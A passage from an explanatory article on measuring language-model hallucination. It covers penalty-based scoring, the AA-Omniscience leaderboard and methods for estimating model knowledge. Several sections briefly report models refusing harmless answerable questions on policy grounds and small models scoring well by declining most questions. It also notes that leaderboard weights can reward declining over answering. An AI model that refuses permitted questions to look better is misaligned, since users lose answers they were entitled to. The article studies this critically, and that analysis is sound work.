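| 50% | 1 | −1 | 48.5 |
| 75% | 3 | −57 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 9 | −225 | −95.5 |

(The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for 75% as 2. This is a slip, since its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

A model scores below zero when the share of its attempts that are right falls below the threshold, and it would then have done better to decline every question. L is right on 79% of its attempts, so its score is positive at a threshold of 75% and negative at 90%. Wei and colleagues, who suggested penalties as an alternative to the F-score, used a penalty of 9 as their example and noted that none of their 2024 models would have scored above zero.

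Other scoring rules can create the same incentive. A tester can give *t* points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which Kalai and colleagues find easier to explain in a prompt. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Pan and colleagues use a "weighted score" that subtracts a fixed amount, which they set at 0.2, for every attempt, right or wrong. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 20%.

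No penalty would put S ahead of L, because L gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But for many real pairs, the penalty decides the ranking. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o leads on accuracy and, narrowly, on F-score (38.4 against 35.0), but trails on net score (−22.6 against −7.2). The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.38, which corresponds to a user who wants an answer only if it has at least a 27% chance of being right. GPT-4o ranks higher for users with a lower threshold, and Claude ranks higher for users with a higher one.

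If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and its score partly reflects whether it guessed correctly. A model that suits a lenient tester will generally do poorly with a strict one. OpenAI's paper proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question, so that one model can adjust and be best at every threshold.

When Kalai and colleagues stated the rule, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Because the models were given the rule, these scores are evidence of overconfidence, unlike the scores of S and L in the table. With the rule stated, the safeguard also improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

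Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A tester who wants to know what users will experience should leave the threshold out. Including it tests whether a model can adjust its caution when told to.

### The best net score a model could get

Net score still mixes knowledge with behaviour, but we can use the definitions to work out how much of a low score a model could have avoided. The derivation below is not a published result.

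With its knowledge fixed, a model gets its highest net score by answering every question it knows and declining every other question. Both *g* and *h* are then zero, and the score equals its knowledge coverage, *a*. The shortfall is the difference between that ceiling and the actual score:

$$a - \big[a(1-h) - (1-a)\,g\big] = ah + (1-a)\,g$$

The shortfall is the share of questions a model declined needlessly plus the share it answered wrongly. S could have scored 30 but scored −1, a shortfall of 31 points, of which 3 come from needless refusals and 28 from wrong answers. L could have scored 70 but scored 48.5, a shortfall of 21.5. L leads S by 49.5 points, 40 of which come from its higher ceiling.

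The remaining 9.5 points don't show that L behaves better, because a model that knows more has fewer unknown questions on which to lose points. The earlier pair of models both guess on half of the questions they don't know and decline a fifth of those they do, yet the shortfall is 44 points for the model with 20% coverage and 26 points for the one with 80%.

It also helps to compare each model's score with what it would have scored by declining every question or by answering every question. S scored one point below the zero it would have received for declining everything. L would have scored 40 by answering everything, and its choices about when to decline added 8.5 points. These comparisons, like the shortfall, require an estimate of *a*.

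### Which metric to use

The guess rate in the table also requires an estimate of *a*. The non-correct hallucination rate, in brackets, is the closest substitute that a tester can calculate from the grader's totals.

| Purpose | Metric | S | L | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given | Attempted-only error rate | 50.9% | 21.3% | Falls if the model knows more or answers only its surest questions |
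| Estimating the total harm from wrong answers | Overall error rate | 28% | 18% | Treats all errors as equally costly and ignores needless refusals |
| Finding out what the model does when it doesn't know | Guess rate (non-correct hallucination rate) | 40% (38.4%) | 60% (53.7%) | The substitute is too low if the model over-refuses, especially if it knows a lot |
| Weighing right answers against wrong ones | Net score, or a score with another penalty | −1 | 48.5 | Depends on the penalty and on how much the model knows |

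## What published totals alone can show

Leaderboards usually publish the grader's totals, or rates calculated from them, but seldom knowledge coverage. Readers can still use these figures to put bounds on how much a model knows and how often it guesses, and the bounds are sometimes tight enough to settle an argument. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test is a convenient example because the firm publishes results for dozens of models.

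### How AA-Omniscience works

At its launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. One question is which JavaScript error type results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts their responses into the usual three grades plus "partly correct". Jackson and colleagues chose it as the grader because its grades agreed with human graders' better than the other models' did.

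The firm tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult, so an error rate on this test doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for questions of different difficulty.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October 2026. The firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. The version in its composite Intelligence Index has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. Net scores averaged 2 points lower than on the first version.

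A single model's hallucination rate can change much more than that. On the old questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a non-correct hallucination rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, on the new questions and at the same reasoning setting, its accuracy was 48% and its rate was 4%. Its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. Some of the errors that disappeared may have been faults in the old questions, which raise the rate most, proportionally, for a model that makes few errors of its own. Rates from the two versions therefore shouldn't be compared with each other.

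### Getting back to the totals

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, net score and the non-correct hallucination rate. Any two of them determine the third, and the share of wrong answers as well. If *C* is accuracy, *N* is net score, *R* is the non-correct rate and *W* is the share wrong, all written as fractions, then

$$W = C - N, \qquad R = \frac{C-N}{1-C}, \qquad C = \frac{N+R}{1+R}$$

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, led in early December 2026 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined or got partly right the remaining 9%. Its non-correct rate, the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers, was therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

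These rates come from rounded figures. An accuracy of 79% could be between 78.5% and 79.5%, and the net score could be off by as much, so the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The range is this wide because so few of Fable's responses are not correct. A difference of three or four points between two very accurate models means little if the reader had to calculate the rates this way.

### The limits on knowledge and guessing

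A model knows at least the questions it got right. It can't know more than those plus all the questions it declined, since it got the rest wrong. With *A* for the share declined, knowledge coverage (*a*) and guess rate (*g*) must satisfy

$$C \le a \le C + A, \qquad \frac{W}{W+A} \le g \le 1$$

The guess rate is at least the non-correct hallucination rate. The two are equal if the model would have got every declined question wrong. If it would have got every declined question right, it answered every question it didn't know, so its guess rate is 100%.

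That upper extreme would require a model to decline only questions it knows. A milder assumption is that its refusals are no worse than random, so it would do no better on the questions it declined than on those it answered. Its coverage then can't exceed its accuracy on attempted questions. Its guess rate can't exceed its attempt rate, because a model that declines at random attempts known and unknown questions at the same rate. Any model with some ability to recognise its own errors will fall below both limits.

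Under the milder assumption, Model S, which got 27% right and 28% wrong, has coverage between 27% and 49% and a guess rate between 38% and 55%. Model L has coverage between 67% and 79% and a guess rate between 54% and 85%. So the totals show that L has higher coverage than S. They don't quite show that L also has a higher guess rate, because the guess-rate ranges overlap by about a point.

The next table applies both sets of limits to four leading models on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) supplies the figures for every model except Fable. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is computed from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. "Neither" includes the few partly correct answers, which the published figures don't separate from refusals.

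| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Neither | Coverage | Guess rate | Guess rate if refusals are no worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 79–88% | 57–100% | 57–91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65–83% | 50–100% | 50–83% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 58–95% | 11–100% | 11–63% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 48–98% | 4–100% | 4–50% |

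The published totals are consistent with all four models knowing 80% of the answers. Argon's accuracy is 31 points below Fable's, but Argon declined half the questions. If it would have got about three-fifths of those right, which may be unlikely, it knows as much as Fable. The more often a model declines, the less its accuracy shows about what it knows, so the models with the lowest hallucination rates are the hardest to judge for knowledge from a leaderboard.

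Published totals can support some conclusions even when the limits they set are wide. In November 2026, the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that benchmarks made Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". Argon's rate was lower, but the claim holds up well against Opus 5.5. Carbon got about 5% of all questions wrong and 7% of those it attempted, compared with 17% and 21% for Opus. When Opus doesn't know an answer, it guesses at least 50% of the time. For Carbon to guess that often, it would have to know about 91% of the test, including nearly nine in ten of the questions it declined. That seems unlikely, because no model on the leaderboard gets more than 79% right.

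### Reasoning effort

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and the leaderboard lists each setting separately. Carbon's non-correct rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Replacing refusals with right answers raises this rate even if the number of wrong answers stays the same, but that can't explain Carbon's whole increase. At medium effort, a 4% rate means that Carbon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, even if it got almost none right. With an accuracy near 50%, the share would be about 2%. At high effort, the share was nearly 5%. So more reasoning led Carbon to give more wrong answers, presumably along with more right ones.

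Fable 5.2 hardly changes between high and maximum effort. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, while its computed hallucination rate stays at about 57%. Effort therefore doesn't have one standard effect that a reader could correct for. A comparison should name the effort setting for each model, and a claim about "Gemini 4 Carbon" in general should hold at more than one setting.

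### Two versions of the same model

Totals are more informative when a developer releases a new version and only a few things could have changed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had a non-correct rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Despite this nine-point rise, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8%. Accuracy rose by the same amount, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score stayed level.

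Fable 5.1's higher accuracy and higher hallucination rate could both result from a greater willingness to answer. If it knew exactly what Fable 5 knew but attempted another 3.6% of the questions and got half of them right, it would produce the same totals. It may also know more, but the accuracy gain alone is not evidence of that, nor is the higher hallucination rate evidence that its judgement got worse.

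Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 attempted 47% of questions, the same share as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 25.1%, and the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from about 22.3% to 21.0%. A change in willingness to answer can't explain this on its own, because a model that only becomes more willing gives more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Unless the small difference is due to chance, GLM-5.2 either knew more or chose better which questions to answer, but the totals don't show which.

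### Why very small models have low hallucination rates

LFM3-1.7B is just behind the two Gemini models, with a rate of 8%. It has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. On the earlier version of the test, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face noticed that the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had almost no hallucinations and was beating the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked whether this was a mistake. OpenBMB, which develops the model, replied that most of the questions were too hard for a model of that size, so it could score well by frequently refusing to answer. OpenBMB had left the result out of its own description of the model for that reason.

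OpenAI's Māori example also applies to a whole test. Refusing every question is the right decision 95% of the time for a model that knows 5% of the answers, but only 20% of the time for a model that knows 80%.

However, a small model doesn't necessarily decline questions it can't answer. MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1 because it declined the vast majority of questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives net scores of −70 to −89 for other models under two billion parameters. A score of −89 means at least 89% of the responses were wrong. These models also have very little knowledge, but they answer nearly every question. A ranking by hallucination rate puts the few small models that decline near the top and the many that guess near the bottom.

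The published figures for MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger relative, allow a fuller reading. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, of all the questions, it attempted 29% and got 8% right, with a non-correct rate of 22%, less than half of Fable 5.2's. But when MiniCPM5-2B answers, it is wrong about 72% of the time, compared with 13% for Fable, so its low non-correct rate reveals little about whether to trust its answers.

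MiniCPM5-2B may still have some judgement about which questions to attempt. It was right on about 28% of its attempts. Qwen3.5 9B, which has more than three times as many parameters, attempted most of the test and got 16% of all the questions right. When it released its results for Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy was strongly related to size among models with downloadable weights. Suppose MiniCPM5-2B, being smaller, knows no more of the answers than Qwen. If it had refused questions at random, it would then have been right on at most about 16% of its attempts. The gap suggests that it picked questions better than chance, but this depends on an assumption about how much it knows, which its totals don't show.

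### What a model could earn by refusing everything

A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have received a net score of zero. At launch, that would have ranked it fourth of 36, because only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of net score but considered it rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate they recorded was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. MiniCPM5-2B has since fallen below that range, at 29%. But refusing everything no longer brings a model close to the top net score, which is now 67.

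The firm's Intelligence Index no longer uses net score for this test. Version 5 gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination", which is one minus the non-correct rate, a weight of 5%. Under those weights, a model that declined every question would score 5 of the available 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got exactly half right.

On this part of the Index, Fable 5.2 earns about 10.0 points and Carbon at high effort about 10.3, a tie given the rounding. Carbon's accuracy is 21 points lower, but its much lower hallucination rate makes up for it. Fable is well ahead on both the net score and the share of right answers, so a reader who wants to compare the two on this test needs the separate figures.

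The weights can also lower the Index contribution of a model near the top of the table when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, and changed nothing else. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its non-correct rate to 60%, but its contribution to the Index would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. This happens whenever a model's non-correct rate is more than twice the share of questions it doesn't get right. It doesn't yet apply to Opus 5.5, whose non-correct rate of 50% is below 70%, twice the 35% of questions it doesn't get right. A developer trying to raise its Index score would have no reason to recover those right answers for a model like Fable 5.2.

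### GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.8

In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* set off a dispute over how to read these rates. It listed non-correct rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its author, Oliver Shrimpton, argued that their size had kept very large models from learning to admit ignorance. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, which Shrimpton estimated at one to two trillion parameters.

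On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter called aesthesia objected that the post's two rates have different denominators. Using the models' accuracies, the commenter calculated that Opus gave wrong answers to 19% of all questions and GLM to 21%.

The firm's own reports confirm the figures. It measured GLM's accuracy at 25.1%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus's accuracy at 46.6% and its net score at 27.4. The wrong-answer shares and attempted-only rates below follow from those figures.

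| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25.1% | 46.6% |
| Wrong (overall error rate) | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Declined or partly right | 53.9% | 34.2% |
| Non-correct hallucination rate | 28.1% | 35.9% |
| Attempted-only error rate | 46% | 29% |
| Net score | 4 | 27 |

Opus is the better choice for questions like these. It gives nearly twice as many right answers as GLM and slightly fewer wrong ones, so an answer from GLM is much more likely to be wrong. Shrimpton's figures don't support the view that GLM is more truthful in use.

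The published totals support a narrower claim, that GLM is less inclined than Opus to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Allowing for needless refusals, where a model declines a question it knows, tends to strengthen this claim. If each model declined a fifth of the questions it knew, GLM's guess rate would be about 31% and Opus's about 46%. That gap is wider than the published one because Opus knows more, so it would have more needless refusals lowering its published rate. The order could reverse only if GLM declined a far larger share of what it knew than Opus did. Even if Opus had no needless refusals, GLM would have to know the answer in at least 30% of the cases where it declined.

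Another commenter argued that the tendency to guess matters in its own right. No model can know about events after its training ended, and its knowledge of other subjects doesn't help it answer questions about them. Suppose some of a user's questions are like those on the test and the rest are ones neither model could know the answer to, and that each model guesses on the unknowable ones at its published non-correct rate. GLM would then give fewer wrong answers overall if the unknowable questions made up more than about 19% of the total. Opus would still give more right answers unless every question was unknowable.

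The post's comparisons with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are better supported. The subtitle's claim that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM is true of the non-correct rates, but it would be true of wrong answers per question only if GPT-5.5's accuracy were about 27% or lower. GPT-5.5 certainly gave more wrong answers than GLM, because with a non-correct rate of 86% it would have needed an accuracy of more than 75% to give fewer, and the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured by September was 67.2%. DeepSeek would have needed an even higher accuracy than GPT-5.5 to give fewer wrong answers than GLM.

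The argument about size is the weakest part of the post. As aesthesia pointed out, DeepSeek V4 Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and had the highest hallucination rate on the list. Hallucination rates vary just as widely among the models under two billion parameters, which are almost the same size. Shrimpton also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM a programming task containing a contradiction, which GLM noticed and DeepSeek didn't. But this is only one task, and it tests whether a model spots a flawed request, not whether it knows the limits of its factual knowledge.

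A third commenter suggested that the two models may be missing different kinds of questions. If Opus gets all but the hardest questions right, its misses may be the ones where a mistake is hardest to notice. GLM also misses many easier questions, where a gap in its knowledge may be easier to recognise. On this view, Opus could have the higher hallucination rate without being worse at judging its own answers. Neither side's arithmetic can test this, because the totals don't show which questions each model missed. Checking it would require each model's grade on every question.

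## Estimating what each model knows

When a model declines questions, a tester has to collect more data to find out how many it would have got right. The simplest method is to make the model answer those questions. Other methods draw many answers to each question, test whether the model can recognise the right answer, or try to predict what it knows without asking it. These methods can give different results for the same question because each uses a different standard for knowing the answer.

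### Forcing an answer

Forced answering takes two runs. In the first, the model may decline to answer. In the second, the tester repeats only the declined questions, removes the prompt's option to abstain, and grades the new answers. Knowledge coverage is the number of right answers from both runs divided by the total number of questions. The second run requires 450 answers from Model S and 155 from Model L.

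Pan and colleagues keep the two prompts as similar as they can. Both ask the model to reason and then answer briefly, and both start with ten worked examples. In the most cautious version of the first prompt, six of the ten examples show a refusal. The second prompt tells the model always to answer, and its examples show answers instead of refusals. Most models rarely refuse under the second prompt, and Pan and colleagues count any refusal as wrong.

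That rule makes the result a minimum. If S still declined 20 of the 450 questions and got 30 of the others right, its coverage would be 30% if it knew none of the 20 and 32% if it knew them all. Its guess rate would be between 40% and 41%. A few remaining refusals therefore change the estimates little, but a tester should report how many there were. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit models too weak to follow the instruction.

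Forcing a model to answer can reveal a lot of knowledge. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions that they should answer and others that they should decline. Under the standard prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67% of all questions on policy grounds, including harmless ones, and got 8% of the answerable questions right. When asked for its best guess, it got about 29% of the answerable questions right, judging by its overall score.

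The same prompt had the opposite effect on Llama-3-8B. Under the standard prompt, it declined almost none of the answerable questions and got 41% right. When asked for its best guess, it got about 35% right. Some of the loss may come from formatting, since the grading requires a close match to the reference answer. Whatever the cause, the best-guess prompt changed the results on questions the model was already willing to answer. A tester can check for this by running the best-guess prompt on a sample of questions that the model answered voluntarily. If the share correct changes much, the forced answers to the declined questions aren't reliable.

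### Sampling several answers

A model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so a single forced answer can misrepresent what the model knows. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead draw ten answers to each question. They label a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They leave out questions with four to six right answers.

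Yang and colleagues needed these labels for CASAL, a method for training models to decline what they don't know. CASAL averages a model's internal activity over the known questions and over the unknown ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then trains a single layer to push the two groups further apart along that direction. The guess rate fell by roughly 30–40%. They also used the labels to check for needless refusals. The refusal rate on known questions went from 18.2% to 19.9% on one dataset and from 7.9% to 7.3% on another, so the drop in guessing didn't come from refusing more questions of every kind.

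Ten answers still leave some doubt about whether a model knows the answer to any one question. If the tries are independent and the model has a 50% chance of being right on each, the rule labels the question known 17% of the time, labels it unknown 17% of the time and leaves it out otherwise. If the chance is 70%, the rule labels the question known only 65% of the time.

The estimated share of facts a model knows is more stable than the labels on individual facts, because errors in both directions partly cancel. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per question about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right. When they resampled the answers, the share of facts passing this test varied by less than one percentage point in 90% of resamples. Eight answers per question were therefore enough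 to estimate how much a model knows, but not to classify every question near the 50% threshold reliably.

An older scheme, from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), sorts facts into four levels by asking each question under several prompts with different worked examples. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if the model always gets it right and "Unknown" if it never does, with "MaybeKnown" and "WeaklyKnown" in between. After further training, models got more than 95% of the HighlyKnown facts right. Among the other levels, accuracy was highest on MaybeKnown facts and lowest on Unknown ones. The scheme needs many prompts. With fewer than ten, models later answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly, which suggests that the label had missed some of what they knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix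 It* (2026) still uses the scheme to choose facts for measuring what a model forgets during training.

The two schemes define "unknown" differently. A question that a model gets right once in ten tries is unknown under the CASAL rule but at least weakly known under the four-level scheme. Guess rates calculated under different schemes therefore can't be compared.

Sampling can also show whether a model could have answered a question it refused. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled new responses to questions on which Llama-3-8B had said "I don't know". When the model gave an answer, it was mostly wrong on many of the questions, but on some it was right more than half the time, and on others nearly always. A model can therefore decline a question on one run even though the answers it gives on other runs are mostly correct.

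Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about memory. The model was given retrieved documents, so some of its right answers may have come from them. Zhang and colleagues also excluded questions that the model refused again in every new response, and these may be the ones it was least able to answer. Still, the result shows that not every refusal reflects a gap in knowledge.

### How the threshold can decide the ranking

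Two more invented models show how much the estimate depends on how often a model must answer a question correctly before the tester counts it as known. The tester asks each model 100 questions. The model gets the solid ones right on almost every try, the shaky ones on some tries, and the absent ones on none.

| | Model A: questions | Model A: attempted | Model B: questions | Model B: attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
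| Solid | 40 | 95% | 40 | 95% |
| Shaky | 30 | 80% | 10 | 60% |
| Absent | 30 | 30% | 50 | 40% |

With a strict threshold, the shaky questions count as unknown, so each model has 60 unknown questions. A attempts 24 of its shaky questions and 9 of its absent ones, for a guess rate of 55%. B attempts 6 shaky questions and 20 absent ones, for a guess rate of 43%. With a lenient threshold, the shaky questions count as known and only the absent ones count as unknown. The guess rates are 30% for A and 40% for B, so the ranking reverses.

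The reversal happens because A answers shaky questions more often than B does, while B more often answers questions it knows nothing about. A single guess rate combines both kinds of question, and the threshold determines the share of each. With the strict threshold, half of A's unknown questions are shaky, compared with a sixth of B's. Leaving out the shaky questions, as the CASAL rule does, again gives guess rates of 30% for A and 40% for B, but it discards 30 of A's questions and only 10 of B's.

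Yang and colleagues found that CASAL reduced hallucination at a range of thresholds. That is good evidence that the training works, but it doesn't show that two different models would rank in the same order at every threshold. Calderon and colleagues also repeated their analysis at five other thresholds, the strictest requiring 99% of answers to be right. The exact shares changed, but their main conclusions held.

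One result does depend on the threshold for how often a model must be right to count as knowing an answer. Telling the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right nearly every time.

### Recognition and hidden knowledge

A model may recognise an answer that it can't produce. To test this, Calderon and colleagues turned their questions into multiple-choice ones with three plausible wrong options. They shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared in each position exactly twice over eight tries, which prevents a model from scoring well by favouring one position. Blind guessing still gets a quarter right. If *P* is the share correct and all guesses are blind, the share of answers the model really recognised is

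$$\frac{P - 0.25}{0.75}$$

so a score of 70% corresponds to recognising 60%. The correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the wrong options.

Recognition tests show that some failures come from the direction in which a question is asked. A model that can say where Oasis played its first gig may not be able to say which band played its first gig at that club. Among the facts it could reproduce in their original context, GPT-5 recalled 83% when asked in the direction Wikipedia states them and 74% in reverse. In the multiple-choice version, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine.

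Calderon and colleagues also tested whether a model had stored each fact at all. In one task, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. In the other, they put the question directly after the passage. They called a fact "encoded" if the model was right more than half the time on either task. The test for counting a fact as known was harder. The model had to be right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, which asked about the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each.

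| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have encoded almost the same share of these facts. GPT-4.1 recalls more of them without reasoning, but GPT-5 recalls more when reasoning is allowed, so a comparison of their knowledge is incomplete without the test conditions.

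Encoding is a poor basis for a guess rate. If "unknown" meant "not encoded", only about 5% of these facts would be unknown to GPT-5, and most of its wrong answers would concern facts it supposedly knew. The user gets a wrong answer whether the model never stored the fact or can't retrieve it. The distinction is more useful to developers, because training on more facts won't help much if the model has already stored them.

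In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how much help a model needs to retrieve an answer. They gave the model only the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer and let it finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected by the cue hardly changed with size, except in the three weakest models, where it was lower.

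The cue can give the answer away. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's, matched for how likely the model had considered them. Models abandoned their original answer about equally often in both cases, but they continued the correct token more confidently than the partner's on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models had some knowledge of the answers, although the cue also supplied information.

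The models also corrected many of the same errors without a cue when they reasoned. Sok and colleagues drew 16 reasoned answers to each question. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This is a very lenient standard, because a model with a 5% chance of being right on each independent try would meet it 56% of the time.

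The most expensive approach scores a list of possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

If the list has one right answer and four wrong ones, and the right one outscores three of the wrong ones, *K* is 0.75. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to the answer, or from its internal activity. For the internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer was right. If the internal score ranks answers better than every output score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

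The researchers tested three open models on roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. By this measure, the models had on average 40% more knowledge internally than in their outputs. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list of answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

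The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models could rank differently on internal knowledge than on their answers. But the method needs access to a model's internal activity, which outside testers of closed models don't have, and its results depend on which wrong answers are on the list. It also credits models with answers that users will practically never see. Forced or sampled answers are therefore a better measure of what a model knows when comparing hallucination rates.

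### Predicting knowledge without an answer

A probe can also work before the model answers. CASAL reads the model's activity at the last token of the question, so the signal reflects whether the question is familiar, not whether a particular answer is right. A probe trained on such signals could label new questions with little compute. But it learns from questions that someone has already labelled, so it inherits the threshold used to label them and any mistakes in those labels. Different estimates of what a model knows can also conflict, as they did when Pan and colleagues compared a probe with two other ways of estimating confidence on Qwen3-32B.

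Sok and colleagues found that models spread their probability more widely over the possible first tokens of an answer when they went on to make a mistake. This spread ranked right answers against wrong ones with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can help decide which questions to sample more heavily, but a label based on it would often be wrong.

Testers can use a fact's popularity to estimate whether a model knows it, without access to the model. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying these figures shows that it recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all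 the popular ones. A tester who assumed Gemini knew none of the rare facts would therefore be wrong about three in five of them. Testers can use popularity to compare the difficulty of sets of questions, but not to tell which answers a given model knows.

Know2Guess shows the same problem with any label that is fixed in advance. Meng and colleagues divided 1,200 questions into four zones when they built the test:

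- Zone A has 420 questions from public datasets about relatively well-known matters.
- Zone B has 300 questions from the same datasets about less well-known matters.
- Zone C has 240 public questions reworded to be trickier, for instance by mentioning a tempting wrong answer.
- Zone D has 240 invented questions with no supported answer.

The zones are the same for every model, so they don't mark where any one model's knowledge ends. Qwen3.5-9B got 61% of the questions right in Zone A, 37% in Zone B and 40% in Zone C. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did much better on the tricky questions in Zone C (47%) than on the unaltered ones in Zone B (29%). Even in the easiest zone, both models made too many errors to treat the questions as known.

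Zone D requires no estimate of what each model knows, because no model should know the answers. Some of its questions are about invented people or objects, such as a mural in the civic hall of a town called Alderport. Others combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, or leave out information needed to choose between two answers. Reviewers checked every question and searched public indexes for an answer.

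Models may recognize invented questions more easily than real gaps in their knowledge. A simple classifier that used only the words and letters in each question separated the invented questions in Zone D from the other zones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Models might use the same cues. Qwen3-8B declined every question in Zone D, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. So a model's guess rate on Zone D may not match its guess rate on real facts it never learned.

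Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, can also distort estimates of what the model knows. A model that has memorised a question may get it right without being able to use the fact in any other context. Meng and colleagues tagged each public question as low, medium or high risk, based on its phrasing, how well known the subject is and how predictable the answer is. They say these tags can't show whether a model was trained on a particular question.

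They then compared accuracy on high-risk and low-risk questions. Matching the two groups on zone, subject and question type left only ten questions in each, and Mistral scored 10 percentage points lower on the high-risk questions. When they matched on zone alone, Mistral scored 42 points higher on the high-risk questions. Such a large change suggests that the groups differed in difficulty, so the tags are useful for finding questions to check but not for correcting a coverage estimate.

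### Making the estimates more reliable

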